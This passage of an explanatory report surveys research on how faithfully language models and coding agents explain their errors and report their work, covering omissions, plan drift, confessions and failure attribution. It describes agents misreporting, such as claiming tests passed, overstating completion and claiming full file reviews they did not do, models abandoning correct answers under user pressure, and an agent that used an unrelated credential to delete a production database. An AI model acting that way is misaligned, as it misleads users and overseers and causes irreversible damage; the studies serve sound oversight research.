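Wu then tested fifteen language models. Each model chose which of two replies was better and gave its reasons. In the next message, Wu calmly stated that the model had chosen the other reply and asked what made that reply stronger. Nine models accepted the false statement in at most 1.5 percent of cases, while the other six accepted it in 4.1 to 33.0 percent. In an example from a pilot study, DeepSeek-V3 criticised one reply as unhelpful and repetitive, then praised it as focused and clear after the false statement.

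Most of the models therefore did much better than people, but they had an easier task. Their original choice was still in the context window, whereas the people in the face experiment held only the wrong photograph. To test how much the models relied on their written reasons, Wu ran a version in which they first stated only their choice. DeepSeek-R1 then accepted the false statement in 51.7 percent of cases, up from 1.5 percent. Acceptance rose significantly in four of the fifteen models, while six almost always rejected the false statement in both versions.

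Wu takes the increase as a sign that some models had been matching text rather than monitoring themselves. Even the version without reasons left each model's stated choice in the conversation, so DeepSeek-R1 accepted a claim that its own transcript contradicted. If its hidden states held a usable trace of its preference, that trace did not prevent the error. The six reliable models' results are not evidence of introspection either, because those models only had to reread one short label.

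The models were also more likely to accept the false statement when their original preference was weak. Explicit pressure had a much larger effect than a calm misstatement. When the user correctly stated which reply a model had preferred but pushed it to change its mind, the median model gave in 91.4 percent of the time. Wu left two of the fifteen models out of this figure because of a flaw in their tests. So a model that can correctly report its earlier choice may still abandon it if the user sounds displeased, as users often do when they have just found an error.

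Researchers could compare explanations of chatbot errors as Johansson and colleagues compared people's reasons. They could collect real errors, insert similar ones, written in the model's style, into other transcripts, and ask the model to explain both. Judges who did not know which errors were real would try to tell the explanations apart. If they could not, an explanation's confidence and detail would give a user no reason to believe that it described the error's actual cause.

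## How closely do agents' accounts of their work match the log?

When a coding agent finishes a task, it normally reports which files it changed, which commands it ran and whether the result works. The agent only has to read its own record correctly to write this report, without any introspection, and anyone with the tool log can check whether the report is accurate.

Suppose an agent plans to read a website's settings, edit the home page and run the tests. According to the log, it read the settings, edited the page, deleted an old folder of images and stopped. An omission is an action the report leaves out, such as the deletion. A false claim describes an action or a success that never occurred, such as "All tests pass." Drift toward the plan means the report follows the stated plan where the work departed from it. The report "I read the settings, edited the page and ran the tests" shows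 all three errors.

### What reports leave out

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared reports with logs in SWE-chat, a public collection of sessions in which developers used coding agents on their own projects. The collection holds 5,851 sessions, 83 percent of them from Claude Code, and 355,942 tool calls. The researchers treated the agent's last message in each session as its report and used a language model to split it into separate claims. They matched each claim to at most one action in the log, using simple rules such as a shared file name where possible and a model's judgement elsewhere.

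omission = 1 − (logged actions that a claim refers to) / (all logged actions)

Omission is the share of an agent's actions that are missing from its report, so a report that covers 3 of 30 actions has an omission of 0.9. The average over 5,115 sessions was 0.906, which means agents mentioned about one action in eleven.

The researchers acknowledge that much of this is unavoidable, because the median session had 59 actions and the median report made four claims. Matching each claim to only one action also raises the figure, so a four-claim report on 59 actions can't score below 0.93, even if one claim correctly states that the agent updated 20 files. The average therefore reflects how short the reports are more than how badly agents read their logs.

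The formula also gives every action the same weight. Opening a file counts as much as any of the 1,148 logged commands of kinds that are hard to reverse, such as deleting a folder and its contents. Omitting a single deletion may make a report dangerous, even though a report that omits 50 file reads may be excellent.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also measured how much of the log a reader could reconstruct. They gave a model only the report and had it list the actions that the report implied, sorted into six types such as reading, writing and running commands. They scored the list against the log:

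F1 = 2 × (actions listed correctly) / (actions listed + actions in the log)

The average score was 0.20 out of a possible 1, and in that sense a reader could recover about a fifth of the log. The score also depends on length, so a reader who lists six actions for a log of 59 scores only 0.18 even if all six are correct. Nobody could retrace the work from a report with a low score, but the report may still be accurate.

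An incomplete report is a weak warning sign, since the omission rate was only about 1.6 percentage points higher where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code. In long sessions, the software may also have cleared old results before the agent wrote its report, which could explain some omissions.

### Drift toward the plan

To measure drift, the researchers turned the plan, the log and the report into sequences of action types. They then looked for the longest series of steps that two sequences share in the same order, even if other steps come in between.

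containment of the report in X = (length of the longest series shared with X) / (steps in the report)

repair = containment in the plan − containment in the log

Suppose an agent planned to read, edit and run. It read and edited but ran nothing, then reported doing all three. All three reported steps are in the plan, a containment of 1, but only two are in the log, a containment of 0.67. Repair is the difference, 0.33. A positive value means that the report resembles the plan more than the work.

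Across the 2,327 sessions with all three records, median repair was exactly zero, and 38.7 percent of sessions had a positive value, so reports weren't generally closer to the plan than to the log. But repair rose as agents departed further from their plans, with a correlation of 0.55. Reports were typically closer to the log when agents had followed their plans exactly, and closer to the plan when agents had departed furthest from it.

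Part of this pattern follows from how repair is calculated. If every planned step appears in the log in the planned order, any series of steps that the report shares with the plan also appears in the log, so repair can't be above zero. The more planned steps the agent drops, the higher repair can be. Controlling for the lengths of the three sequences barely changed the result, but it doesn't remove this link. Pairing each plan and log with a report from an unrelated session would show how much of the correlation comes from the formula alone.

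The action types are also broad. Searching the test files can count as the same type of action as running the tests, so the measure misses some false claims that a human reader would notice at once.

Some real drift would not be surprising, because the plan is a tidy summary and is often still in the context window when the agent writes its report. The researchers leave the cause open. They also found that agents abandoned 27.7 percent of their planned steps on average. This did no visible harm, since how far agents strayed from a plan did not predict whether the developer later changed their code.

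### Claims that the log doesn't support

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich had also hoped to measure false claims. They used simple rules to check whether the log supported each claim, and a language model decided the cases the rules couldn't settle. This procedure rated 35.3 percent of claims as unsupported. The researchers then judged 99 of the model's cases by hand, without seeing its decisions.

| | Model: supported | Model: unsupported |
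|---|---|---|
| By hand: supported | 29 | 7 |
| By hand: unsupported | 37 | 26 |

The two agreed on 55 of the 99 claims, or 55.6 percent. Two judges who handed out their verdicts at random in the same proportions would agree on about 45.5 percent. Cohen's kappa measures how far agreement exceeds chance, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect:

kappa = (0.556 − 0.455) / (1 − 0.455) = 0.185

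This is far too low for a usable measure, and the errors mostly favoured the agent. The model accepted 37 claims that the researchers rejected, and rejected only 7 that they accepted. The researchers therefore drew no conclusion about how common false claims are. The hand coding doesn't supply a rate either, because they chose the 99 claims to cover the model's different verdicts, not to represent all reports.

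One agent reported that all tests passed, but the only commands it had run were searches through the test files. Another claimed to have created a pull request (a proposal to merge code changes) when it had only looked things up.

In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026), one researcher compared 435 reports from the same collection with the records of the work, and another verified the judgements. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of the reports, or 37 percent.

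To see what goes wrong, Yang and colleagues classified 339 claims from cases in which a user challenged the agent and the agent conceded the point. Some claims fell into more than one category.

| Category | Share of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69.3 percent | The agent reported "Done" after sending its changes to the wrong repository |
| Misreported observations | 13.3 percent | It reported 14 open to-do items when there were 10 |
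| Faulty technical explanations | 12.4 percent | It stated a possible cause of a fault as an established one |
| Misattributed evidence | 8.3 percent | It reported that a new version was running well, but the health check was for an older one |

Only 13 of the 339 claims misstated whether or when an action had happened, or what it had changed. A typical false claim exaggerated what the agent's real actions had achieved. One agent, for example, had merged the changes and passed 225 tests before it wrongly wrote "Done". The proportions may differ for errors that users never notice or agents never concede.

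The faulty explanations most resemble a chatbot's account of its own error. In one case, an app played no sound. A helper agent suggested that an audio component might not be receiving any sound, and the main agent then reported as fact that the component produced silent streams. No test had isolated that component as the cause, so a reader with the full record could see that this was only a possibility.

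Automated checking can work much better than it did for Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich. Yang and colleagues built a detector on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and used their categories to guide what it checked. It caught 87 percent of the false or unsupported claims, and 91 percent of its flags were correct. The same model caught only 60 percent when they just asked it to find unfaithful claims. The researchers counted the human annotations as correct when calculating these figures, and they warn that the detector may share some of the annotations' errors.

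Users also complain about false reports. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, used a language model to find 16,118 episodes in 20,574 sessions in which a developer corrected or objected to something an agent had done. Inaccurate reporting occurred in 22.6 percent of these episodes, and that share rose over time even as the episodes became less common overall. The method misses any false report that the developer believed.

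### Reporting unfinished work as finished

Users rely heavily on an agent's claim that it has completed a task. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) tested such claims in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*. They asked agents to review collections of files, such as the code of a billing service, and to state what the review had covered. A program then checked the tool results to see which files each agent had opened. The check was lenient, counting a file as opened if even one line unique to it appeared in those results.

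| Outcome in 1,140 runs with 12 models | Share |
|---|---|
| The agent opened every file | 32.1 percent |
| It missed files and said so | 13.3 percent |
| It missed files and didn't mention it | 18.7 percent |
| It missed files but claimed a complete review | 35.9 percent |

About four in five incomplete reviews were therefore misleading. All the files would have fitted in each model's context window, so lack of space doesn't explain the gaps. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2 percent of the defects the researchers had planted in the files, compared with 32.4 percent for agents that had opened every file.

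Smyth and colleagues suspect that training rewards reports that look successful, but did not test this. They also warn against applying their rates to agents' work in general. They used only five scenarios, and made them demanding because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour.

On easier tasks, false reports of finished work can be rare. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) describes small coding jobs that each offered a shortcut that looked like a finished solution. In 12 runs each, most of the 14 agent set-ups never reported a job as done after taking the shortcut. The worst two did so twice.

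The rate of false success claims also depends on which conversations are counted. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) compared what the agent told the customer with the company's database in 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations. The agent claimed success in 616 of the 1,730 conversations that failed, which is 36 percent of the failures but only 6 percent of all conversations. It claimed success in 45 percent of failed airline tasks and 47 percent of failed retail tasks, but only 3 percent of failed telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result independently. Such checks may discourage false claims, though the three settings differ in other ways.

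Admissions of failure seem more reliable than claims of success. In *AgentSWE* (2026), a test in which coding agents had to build or improve other agents, the records contradicted nine final reports that claimed completion and none of the 21 that admitted failure or partial completion. The numbers are small, and the agents volunteered these admissions before anyone had complained. ChatGPT apologized for the giraffe only after being accused, so its apology doesn't deserve the same trust.

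Agents may have the evidence for an accurate report and simply not use it. Xu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *MCAIR*, gave small open models tasks that they could not complete as instructed, for example because a file was unreadable. An overstatement is then easy to define:

overstatement: completion according to the log = 0, completion according to the report = 1

Qwen3-8B overstated its success in 80.9 percent of runs when the prompt urged it not to give up. Asking it to report any limitations lowered this to 33.1 percent. The researchers then added a probe to detect signs of a coming overstatement in the model's hidden states. When the probe found them, the software prompted the model to review its history and check its claims. The two rates fell to 19.7 and 9.8 percent. The experiment doesn't show how much the probe contributed, since a review in every run might have worked just as well.

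### When the failure is in plain sight

In most of these tests, agents choose their own actions, so they have different things to report. Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Failure-Transparent Agents*, removed this difference by fixing the failure in advance. In each of their 100 invented tasks, the model receives a user's request and a prepared message showing that the necessary tool has failed, for example because a page didn't load or an attachment is missing. The model can't retry and has to answer with what it has. The researchers keep a list, hidden from the model, of the evidence that a truthful claim of success would need.

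The researchers gave the tasks to six models under three sets of instructions and collected two answers for each combination. People scored all 3,600 answers. The baseline instructions asked only for an accurate and helpful response. The transparency instructions also banned unsupported claims. The third set, which the researchers call an evidence contract, required a report with four headings: status, evidence, limitation and next action.

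| Share of answers | Baseline | Transparency | Evidence contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claimed a success that had not occurred | 22.8 percent | 9.3 percent | 0.8 percent |
| Invented details | 28.3 percent | 14.3 percent | 0.8 percent |
| Useful to the user | 74.9 percent | 89.2 percent | 98.8 percent |

The structured report helped all six models. Claude Sonnet 5's rate of falsely claiming success fell from 34 percent to zero. Nvidia's Nemotron Super 3 still falsely claimed success in 20.5 percent of answers under the transparency instructions, but in 2 percent with the structured report's four headings.

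The baseline figure should be read with care because most of the tasks put pressure on the model. In some, the user demanded one of a fixed set of answers. An invented example would be asking "Did the tests pass, yes or no?" after the test program had crashed. The first three models tested falsely claimed success in 85 percent of these fixed-answer tasks. With neutral requests, their rate of false claims was already close to zero.

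Models can therefore report a visible failure correctly when nobody pushes them for a different answer. The file reviews were harder to report correctly because, unlike an error message, a file the agent never opened leaves no line in the log. To notice that it skipped a file, the agent has to compare everything it did with everything the user asked for.

The evidence contract has not been shown to help when a failure is not explicit, because every task in the benchmark contains an explicit one. Zhu and colleagues also included no tasks in which the tools worked, so they could not test whether the format might make agents deny real successes. The results don't show whether the headings or the stricter wording that came with them made the difference.

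### The PocketOS account, sentence by sentence

Outsiders can partly check the PocketOS agent's account of the database deletion. Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* contains the agent's full reply and the command it ran. Railway gave its own version in Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, which reproduces the same command. Neither company published the whole log.

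The command was a single request to Railway's API, containing the volumeDelete operation and the ID of a storage volume. The table follows the agent's reply in order and leaves out a closing list that mostly repeats the rest.

| What the agent wrote, in paraphrase | What the published record shows | Result |
|---|---|---|
| It guessed that deleting a staging volume would affect only staging | The command names no environment, and Railway describes the volume as a production volume | The deletion is confirmed, the guess is not, and "staging volume" is probably wrong |
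| It didn't verify this, or check whether environments shared the volume's ID | Only the deletion command is public | Open; the full log would settle it |
| It didn't read Railway's documentation on volumes | The same | Open |
| Its rules prohibited destructive git commands unless the user requested them | Crane considers the quoted rules consistent with Cursor's and PocketOS's own | Supported, though this was not a git command |
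| Deleting a volume is the most destructive and irreversible action possible | The interface offered no undo, but Railway recovered the data | Overstated |
| Crane never asked it to delete anything | Crane describes a routine task, and Railway also writes that nobody told the agent to delete a database | Supported |
| It acted on its own to fix a credential mismatch | Both companies give a similar reason, but may have taken it from the agent | Open |
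| It should have asked first or found a safer solution | – | A judgement, not a report |

The statement about the documentation would matter more if reading the documentation could have prevented the deletion. In *Postgress volume lost*, a thread on Railway's support forum, an employee quotes the documentation's warning that the operation permanently deletes a volume and all its data. The agent could have learned from this warning that the deletion was final, but not that the volume belonged to the live system.

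Crane also believed at first that the backups were gone. Over 30 hours after the deletion, he wrote that Railway still couldn't say whether recovery was possible, and PocketOS had gone back to a three-month-old copy. According to Abdelwahab, the backups only appeared to be unavailable. Mallett (2026) reports in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* that PocketOS had its data back two days after the outage. The word "irreversible", like the Replit agent's claim about the rollback, concerned a provider's systems, and the agent's record could not show what Railway kept elsewhere.

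Nobody can measure drift in this case, because no plan from before the deletion is public. The most serious fault in the agent's explanation is that it never mentions the digital key the agent took from an unrelated file. According to Crane, PocketOS had created this key to manage web addresses, without realising that it could also delete production data. Abdelwahab confirms that the key gave access to the whole account.

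Someone who read only the agent's reply would conclude that the agent should have asked before deleting anything, but wouldn't learn that a key with far too many permissions was stored in an ordinary file, where another agent could find it too.

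## What is a rereading of the transcript good for?

A model that rereads the transcript carefully can find the step where the work went wrong and quote lines that a person can check. It can also point out an ambiguous instruction or suggest causes for an engineer to test. None of this requires introspection, so a model other than the one that made the error can do it. For example, the PocketOS agent never mentioned the key it had taken from an unrelated file, but any careful reader of the full log could have pointed it out.

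### Evidence that no agent used

The evidence needed to catch an error is often in the log before the run fails. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had Claude read 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 72 percent of the runs, the log contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in 88 percent of those, no agent acted on it. The errors typically occurred in the first fifth of the run, long before any visible failure.

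In one reported case, an agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. It renamed its account "Alex Turner" and sent the question to somebody else. For the remaining 81 turns, it said it was waiting for a reply. Anyone who reads the log from the beginning can see that the question never reached Alex.

Claude had to cite a specific place in the log for every step it named, so people can check its findings. The findings are still one model's interpretation, and nobody reran the failed runs to test them.

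A plain text search found that in 26 of 58 runs from one collection, a provider's content filter had stopped the agent in charge, and the surrounding software had then issued a final answer that no agent had written. An agent's own account would probably not have revealed this. If a user had asked one of those agents to justify the answer, it might well have given a reason.

A rereading can also show that the instructions were at fault. If a user asks an agent to delete "the old orders table" and there are two older tables, any reader can see that the request has two meanings. In 13 of the 95 runs, Claude traced the error to the stage that sets the task's goal, limits and permissions. But *Verifying the Verifiers* found that weaker models too often blamed an agent's failure on a defective task, and wrote plausible defences of the agent instead of finding the cause. The best set-up let GPT-5.2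 Codex run code in a sandbox, an isolated test environment, and came close to human agreement, with a kappa of 0.833. Even when an instruction is ambiguous, showing that the ambiguity caused the error requires a rerun with clearer wording.

Developers can make a rereading easier to check by restricting what the model may conclude. The prompts in *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem* (2026) make a model reread the same log several times and open every part it has not yet read. The model may change its answer only if it finds an earlier cause and supports it with an exact quotation. The prompts also forbid it to change the answer just to seem responsive, a risk when an annoyed user asks the same question twice.

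A reader that did not do the work may even be preferable, because a model may be more likely to point out a mistake when the transcript presents it as someone else's. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) cites an experiment that placed identical wrong claims either in a model's own reasoning or in messages from users, tools or memory. The rate of explicit corrections was 23 to 93 percentage points higher, depending on the test, when the claims appeared in those messages.

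### Finding the faulty step

To measure how well models locate an error, researchers need failed runs in which they know the faulty step. In *Who&When Pro*, Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026) created 12,326 such runs. For each one, they replayed a successful run exactly up to some step, injected one error there and let the agent continue. A judge model then reads the finished run and has to name the agent responsible, the step and the type of error. The dataset's page, *whowhen pro*, lists 17 types, including numerical errors and repetitive looping.

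Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, tested three judges on 311 of these runs, in which an agent plays a text game about household tasks. In one run, the agent says a book is ready to put away, although an earlier step recorded that the book wasn't there. To find this error properly, a judge has to compare the two steps. Each run has 30 steps, so a random guess would be right about 3 percent of the time.

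| Judge | Found the faulty step |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 58.8 percent |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 57.2 percent |
| o3 | 56.3 percent |

When Xu and Gao removed the agent's written reasoning, these scores fell by 42 to 46 points. A reader who sees only the actions and results may therefore do much worse. This matters because software often discards old reasoning.

However, the injected errors were unusually easy to recognise. A simple word-counting program that looked at each step separately found the faulty one in all 311 runs. In all but one run, the agent's reasoning also stopped right after the error because of how Liu and colleagues built the dataset. Judges trained on these runs scored 99.7 to 100 percent, but lost 31 to 99 points when Xu and Gao added reasoning after the error. The three untrained judges in the table lost at most 9 points, so they were not relying only on where the reasoning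 stopped.

Failures that agents produce on their own are a better guide to everyday use. In a different collection, Xu and Gao found that GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V4 Pro each located 54.5 percent of 55 such failures. In *CatchBench* (2026), GPT-5.5 named the decisive mistake in 45.2 percent of failed runs, and newer models still missed about half. The best method that ignored the content of the steps scored 21.1 percent. A model's suggestion is a sensible place to start reading a long log, but the engineer will probably have to look elsewhere about half the time.

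### The step a reader blames and the step that lost the run

All these scores compare a model's answer with a label. In most collections of natural failures, the label is itself somebody's reading of the log. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, checked such readings against what the agent actually does. They restarted a coding agent many times from different points in a failed run and counted how often it went on to succeed:

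V(t) = probability that the agent succeeds if it continues from just after step t

drop at step t = V(t − 1) − V(t)

Suppose an agent still succeeds 60 percent of the time when restarted after step 12, but only 10 percent of the time when restarted after step 13, where it adopts a wrong theory about a bug. An error message may not appear until step 20, when the task is already lost, so a reader who blames step 20 has found a symptom of the mistake made at step 13.

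Shen and colleagues applied this to 47 failed runs of an agent built on Qwen3.6-27B, with an average of 331 restarts per run. Four OpenAI models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, read each run and tried to name the first mistake. Of their 188 answers, 26 reported no mistake and 162 named a step. Only 7 named the step where the chance of success dropped most. In 66 percent of the 162, the chance of success didn't drop at all at the named step. GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra also reported a mistake in 8 of 10 runs that had succeeded.

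A human annotator with a background in software engineering also had trouble. The annotator read 30 of the failed runs, and the chance of success did not drop at 5 of the 10 labels that the researchers could test.

The readers may still be right about what counts as a mistake, despite these results. If the agent makes the same blunder nearly every time it reaches a certain point, its chance of success is already low before the blunder, so the blunder can't lower it much further. A real mistake that the agent usually repairs later would not cause a drop either. The measurements are also rough. The researchers restarted the agent only 16 times on each side of most labels, so a real drop of 10 or 15 points could easily go unnoticed.

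The distinction matters most to someone trying to rescue a run. Restarting at the point the measurements recommended raised the expected success rate from 44 to 57 percent, while restarting at a step named by a judge lowered the rate by 3 to 8 points.

Some failures may have no single decisive step. About two thirds of the labels came from runs in which no step accounted for half of the total loss, because the agent's prospects declined gradually. If a user asks "Where did you go wrong?" about such a run, any answer that names one step will oversimplify the failure.

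### Rerunning the changed step

Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue against attributing an agent's behaviour to something in its history without an experiment. A finished transcript can show that two things happened together, but not that one caused the other. For example, an agent may fail after skipping a check, but one study they cite found that missing or faulty checks were also frequent in successful runs.

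Under their proposal, an engineer restores the agent and its surroundings to a point partway through the run, changes only the part of the history that the explanation cites as the cause, and lets the agent continue. The change might repair an earlier error or attribute the same text to a different source. It might also replace the history with neutral text of the same length, to test whether the agent is just reacting to how long the conversation is.

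Several methods already combine reading with reruns. *DoVer* (2025) treats a claim about the faulty step as a hypothesis to test. Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalFlow*, score each step by intervening on it and looking for a small repair that turns the failure into a success. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *REFLECT*, add one more stage:

1. A model reads the run and names a suspect step.
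2. The software replays the run with a correction written for that diagnosis.
3. If the outcome changes, the model uses the difference between the two runs to refine its diagnosis.

On four benchmarks, this method located errors more accurately than other methods using the same reader model. The results support using a rereading to choose which experiment to run first.

A helpful hint might rescue a run whatever had gone wrong with it, so a successful correction doesn't prove that the diagnosis was right. According to Pakhomov and Nijkamp, Lin and colleagues therefore also tried a placebo message and corrections at the wrong step. The diagnosis is supported only if its correction works better than these.

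Restoring a run accurately can be hard. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test environment whose tools sometimes failed at random, then restored each state several times. The copies always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tool failures were rare, and in 20 when they were more common. The saved states had left out the position in the sequence of random numbers that determined when a tool would fail. Once the researchers saved that too, all the copies matched the original.

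The mismatches never changed the final result in this experiment, which involved no language model. Rerunning many times with fresh random numbers would also reduce the problem, since the engineer would then compare rates instead of individual runs. Editing the transcript but forgetting the world outside it is a more serious mistake. If the agent has already deleted a file, removing the deletion from its history doesn't bring the file back.

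Rereading the transcript is a reasonable way to choose which suspected causes to test first, and testing one cause takes much less computation than restarting a run from every step. In the CHIVE experiments, predictions of the effects of edits were just as accurate when based on the transcript alone as when based on the transcript and hidden states.

### Asking for a confession

OpenAI uses confessions to try to train models to reread their own work honestly. *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an experiment with a version of GPT-5 Thinking. After answering, the model receives a system message requesting a report in which it lists every explicit or implied instruction that the answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties or difficult judgements.

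In OpenAI's example, a user wanted a letter from a chef in which the sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, as though it had counted. The first sentence has 11 words. In its confession, the model reported that it had tried to alternate the lengths but not met the requirement.

The model can do this without access to its hidden states, because the request and the letter are both in the context window when it writes the report. Anyone else could count the words too. Confessions also worked when the model had answered without any written reasoning, so they don't depend on having a reasoning trace to reread.

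OpenAI reports that the model broke an instruction and failed to confess it in only 4.4 percent of cases, averaged over tests designed to provoke bad behaviour. This is a share of all cases, including those in which the model did nothing wrong. A user who wants to know how often the model hides a violation needs a different figure:

miss rate = (violations the model did not confess) / (all violations)

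If the model broke an instruction in half of all cases, missing a violation in 4.4 percent of all cases would mean that it missed 8.8 percent of its violations. If it broke one in a fifth of cases, it would have missed 22 percent.

Almost all the misses occurred when the instructions were unclear or the model had not detected its mistake. OpenAI considers such misses mostly benign because they are not attempts to deceive. But people who ask a chatbot why it got something wrong are often asking about this kind of error, so confessions are likely to be more useful for revealing shortcuts than for explaining unintentional mistakes.

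A separate model scores the confessions during training, usually without conclusive information about whether the answer broke a rule. The method therefore depends on honest confessions being easier to write than convincing false ones. In an experiment that supports this assumption, the researchers used a weak judge, and the model learned to write answers that the judge overrated, but its confessions became more accurate. A judge could hardly score a motive, so the report sensibly covers whether the answer followed the instructions and leaves out what the model was thinking when it wrote the answer.

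OpenAI called the method a proof of concept and planned to test it at a larger scale. It does not appear to have published such a test.

### When a rereading passes for a memory

"The notes were out of date" is a claim someone can check. "I trusted the notes because I was in a hurry" adds a motive and makes the whole sentence sound like something the model remembers. The user may then stop looking for the cause, because the system that made the error seems to have explained it. The user may also choose the wrong fix, such as telling the agent to take its time instead of correcting the notes. And a user who reads the answer as regret may expect the agent to do better next time, though a new session normally starts without any record of the conversation.

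Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, shows how readily models give this sort of explanation. Six models read three people's handwritten answers to a question about happiness and had to match each answer to a writer aged 17, 28 or 45. The 17-year-old had written the most formal answer, and several models usually attributed it to an adult. In 603 sessions, Lee then revealed the correct ages and asked the model what had led it to its choices.

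Models blamed the text or the set-up, or defended their original reasoning, in only 4 of the 603 explanations. Lee counted these by searching for certain phrases, and the 603 sessions include those in which the model had matched everything correctly. The count therefore doesn't show that models accepted fault in the other 599.

DeepSeek V4's explanations were the most self-critical. Of its 114 explanations, 68 used the word "stereotype" or a related form, and 108 opened by thanking the user. Yet when the models received no background about the texts, DeepSeek had the lowest accuracy of the six (23 percent, where guessing would give 33) and the highest average confidence (88 percent). Because the model with the most fluent diagnosis of the bias was also the most affected by it, Lee concludes that such explanations are better seen as "a genre of plausible text generation" than as a readout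 of the process behind the judgement.

That conclusion is reasonable, but DeepSeek's diagnosis may still have been correct. In the sessions without background, it attributed the teenager's formal answer to an adult 38 times out of 42, which is what a stereotype about formal writing would produce. Any reader who knew the true ages could have suggested the same cause. People can also know about a prejudice and still act on it. The contrast between diagnosis and judgement rests largely on one model and three short texts, so it can't show how often self-criticism occurs without accuracy.

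Another of Lee's experiments bears on the suggested cause. Before some sessions, Lee reminded the models in one sentence that people adapt their style to their audience, as a student might when writing for a teacher. GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy rose from 63 to 84 percent. DeepSeek's fell from 23 to 18 percent, which could be chance. Pointing DeepSeek towards the problem in advance did not noticeably help, even though it could describe the problem fluently afterwards.

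The study can't show whether explaining a mistake helps a model avoid repeating it. Every session started without any memory of earlier ones, so no explanation could influence a later session, and Lee does not claim that the models failed to learn. Lee suggests presenting the texts again in a different order within the same session, after the explanation. But the correct ages would still be in the context window, and the model could copy them. New texts by other writers would make a better test.

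Lee also used AI tools to carry out the study, and one of them invented a quotation as evidence. A person caught it before publication. Quotations let people check a rereading against the transcript, but an unchecked quotation may be invented.

### An explanation, marked up and rewritten

In this invented case, the owner of an online shop asks an agent to delete the test database. There are two databases, and the agent deletes the one the shop is using.

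| Line | Time | Action | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10:01 | List the databases | orders_a, orders_b |
| 2 | 10:02 | Read notes.txt | "orders_a = test copy" (file last edited 14 months ago) |
| 3 | 10:03 | Count the rows in orders_a | 48,210 |
| 4 | 10:04 | Look up the last change to orders_a | Today, 10:03 |
| 5 | 10:05 | Delete orders_a | Deleted |
| 6 | 10:06 | Load the shop's website | Error: orders_a not found |

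The reasoning trace is also still available. Between lines 4 and 5, the agent wrote, "According to the notes, orders_a is the test copy, so I can delete it."

When the owner asks what happened, the agent gives an explanation of five sentences:

| Sentence | Status | What the record supports |
|---|---|---|
| "I deleted orders_a, which the shop's website was using." | Checkable in the log | True, according to lines 5 and 6 |
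| "I never checked whether it was still in use." | Checkable in the log | False: line 4 is such a check, and its result was a warning |
| "Just before deleting it, I wrote, 'According to the notes, orders_a is the test copy, so I can delete it.'" | Quoted from written reasoning | The quotation is accurate and dates from before the deletion |
| "I chose the wrong database because the notes were out of date." | Testable causal guess | The notes are old and wrong, but only a rerun can show whether they caused the choice |
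| "I was overconfident and wanted to finish quickly." | Unsupported claim about inner states | Nothing |

The second sentence sounds candid but would mislead the owner. She might tell the agent to check for recent changes before it deletes anything, although it had already checked. It would help her more to know that the agent had a warning and went ahead anyway, as agents did in most of the runs that Wang and colleagues studied.

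To test the fourth sentence, an engineer could restore copies of both databases and restart the agent many times from just after line 1. In half the runs, the engineer would replace the line about orders_a in the notes with a neutral remark. The restart has to come before the agent's written reasoning, because that reasoning repeats what was in the notes. If the agent deleted orders_a in 26 of 30 runs with the original notes and in 5 of 30 with the neutral ones, the notes clearly contributed. If the numbers were 26 and 25, the engineer would have to look for another cause, perhaps the order of the list in line 1.

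A version of the explanation that makes each status plain could read:

> The log shows that the agent deleted orders_a at 10:05 and that the shop's website then failed because the database was missing. Before the deletion, the agent had looked up the last change to orders_a, which was only two minutes old and suggested that the database was in use. It had also written in its reasoning, "According to the notes, orders_a is the test copy, so I can delete it." The out-of-date notes may have caused the deletion, but nobody has tested this by rerunning the task without the line about orders_a. The record does not show why the agent went ahead despite the recent change, and it contains no evidence of overconfidence or haste.

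Any model with the same log and trace could have written this version. The owner can correct the notes at once and decide later whether the rerun is worth the trouble.
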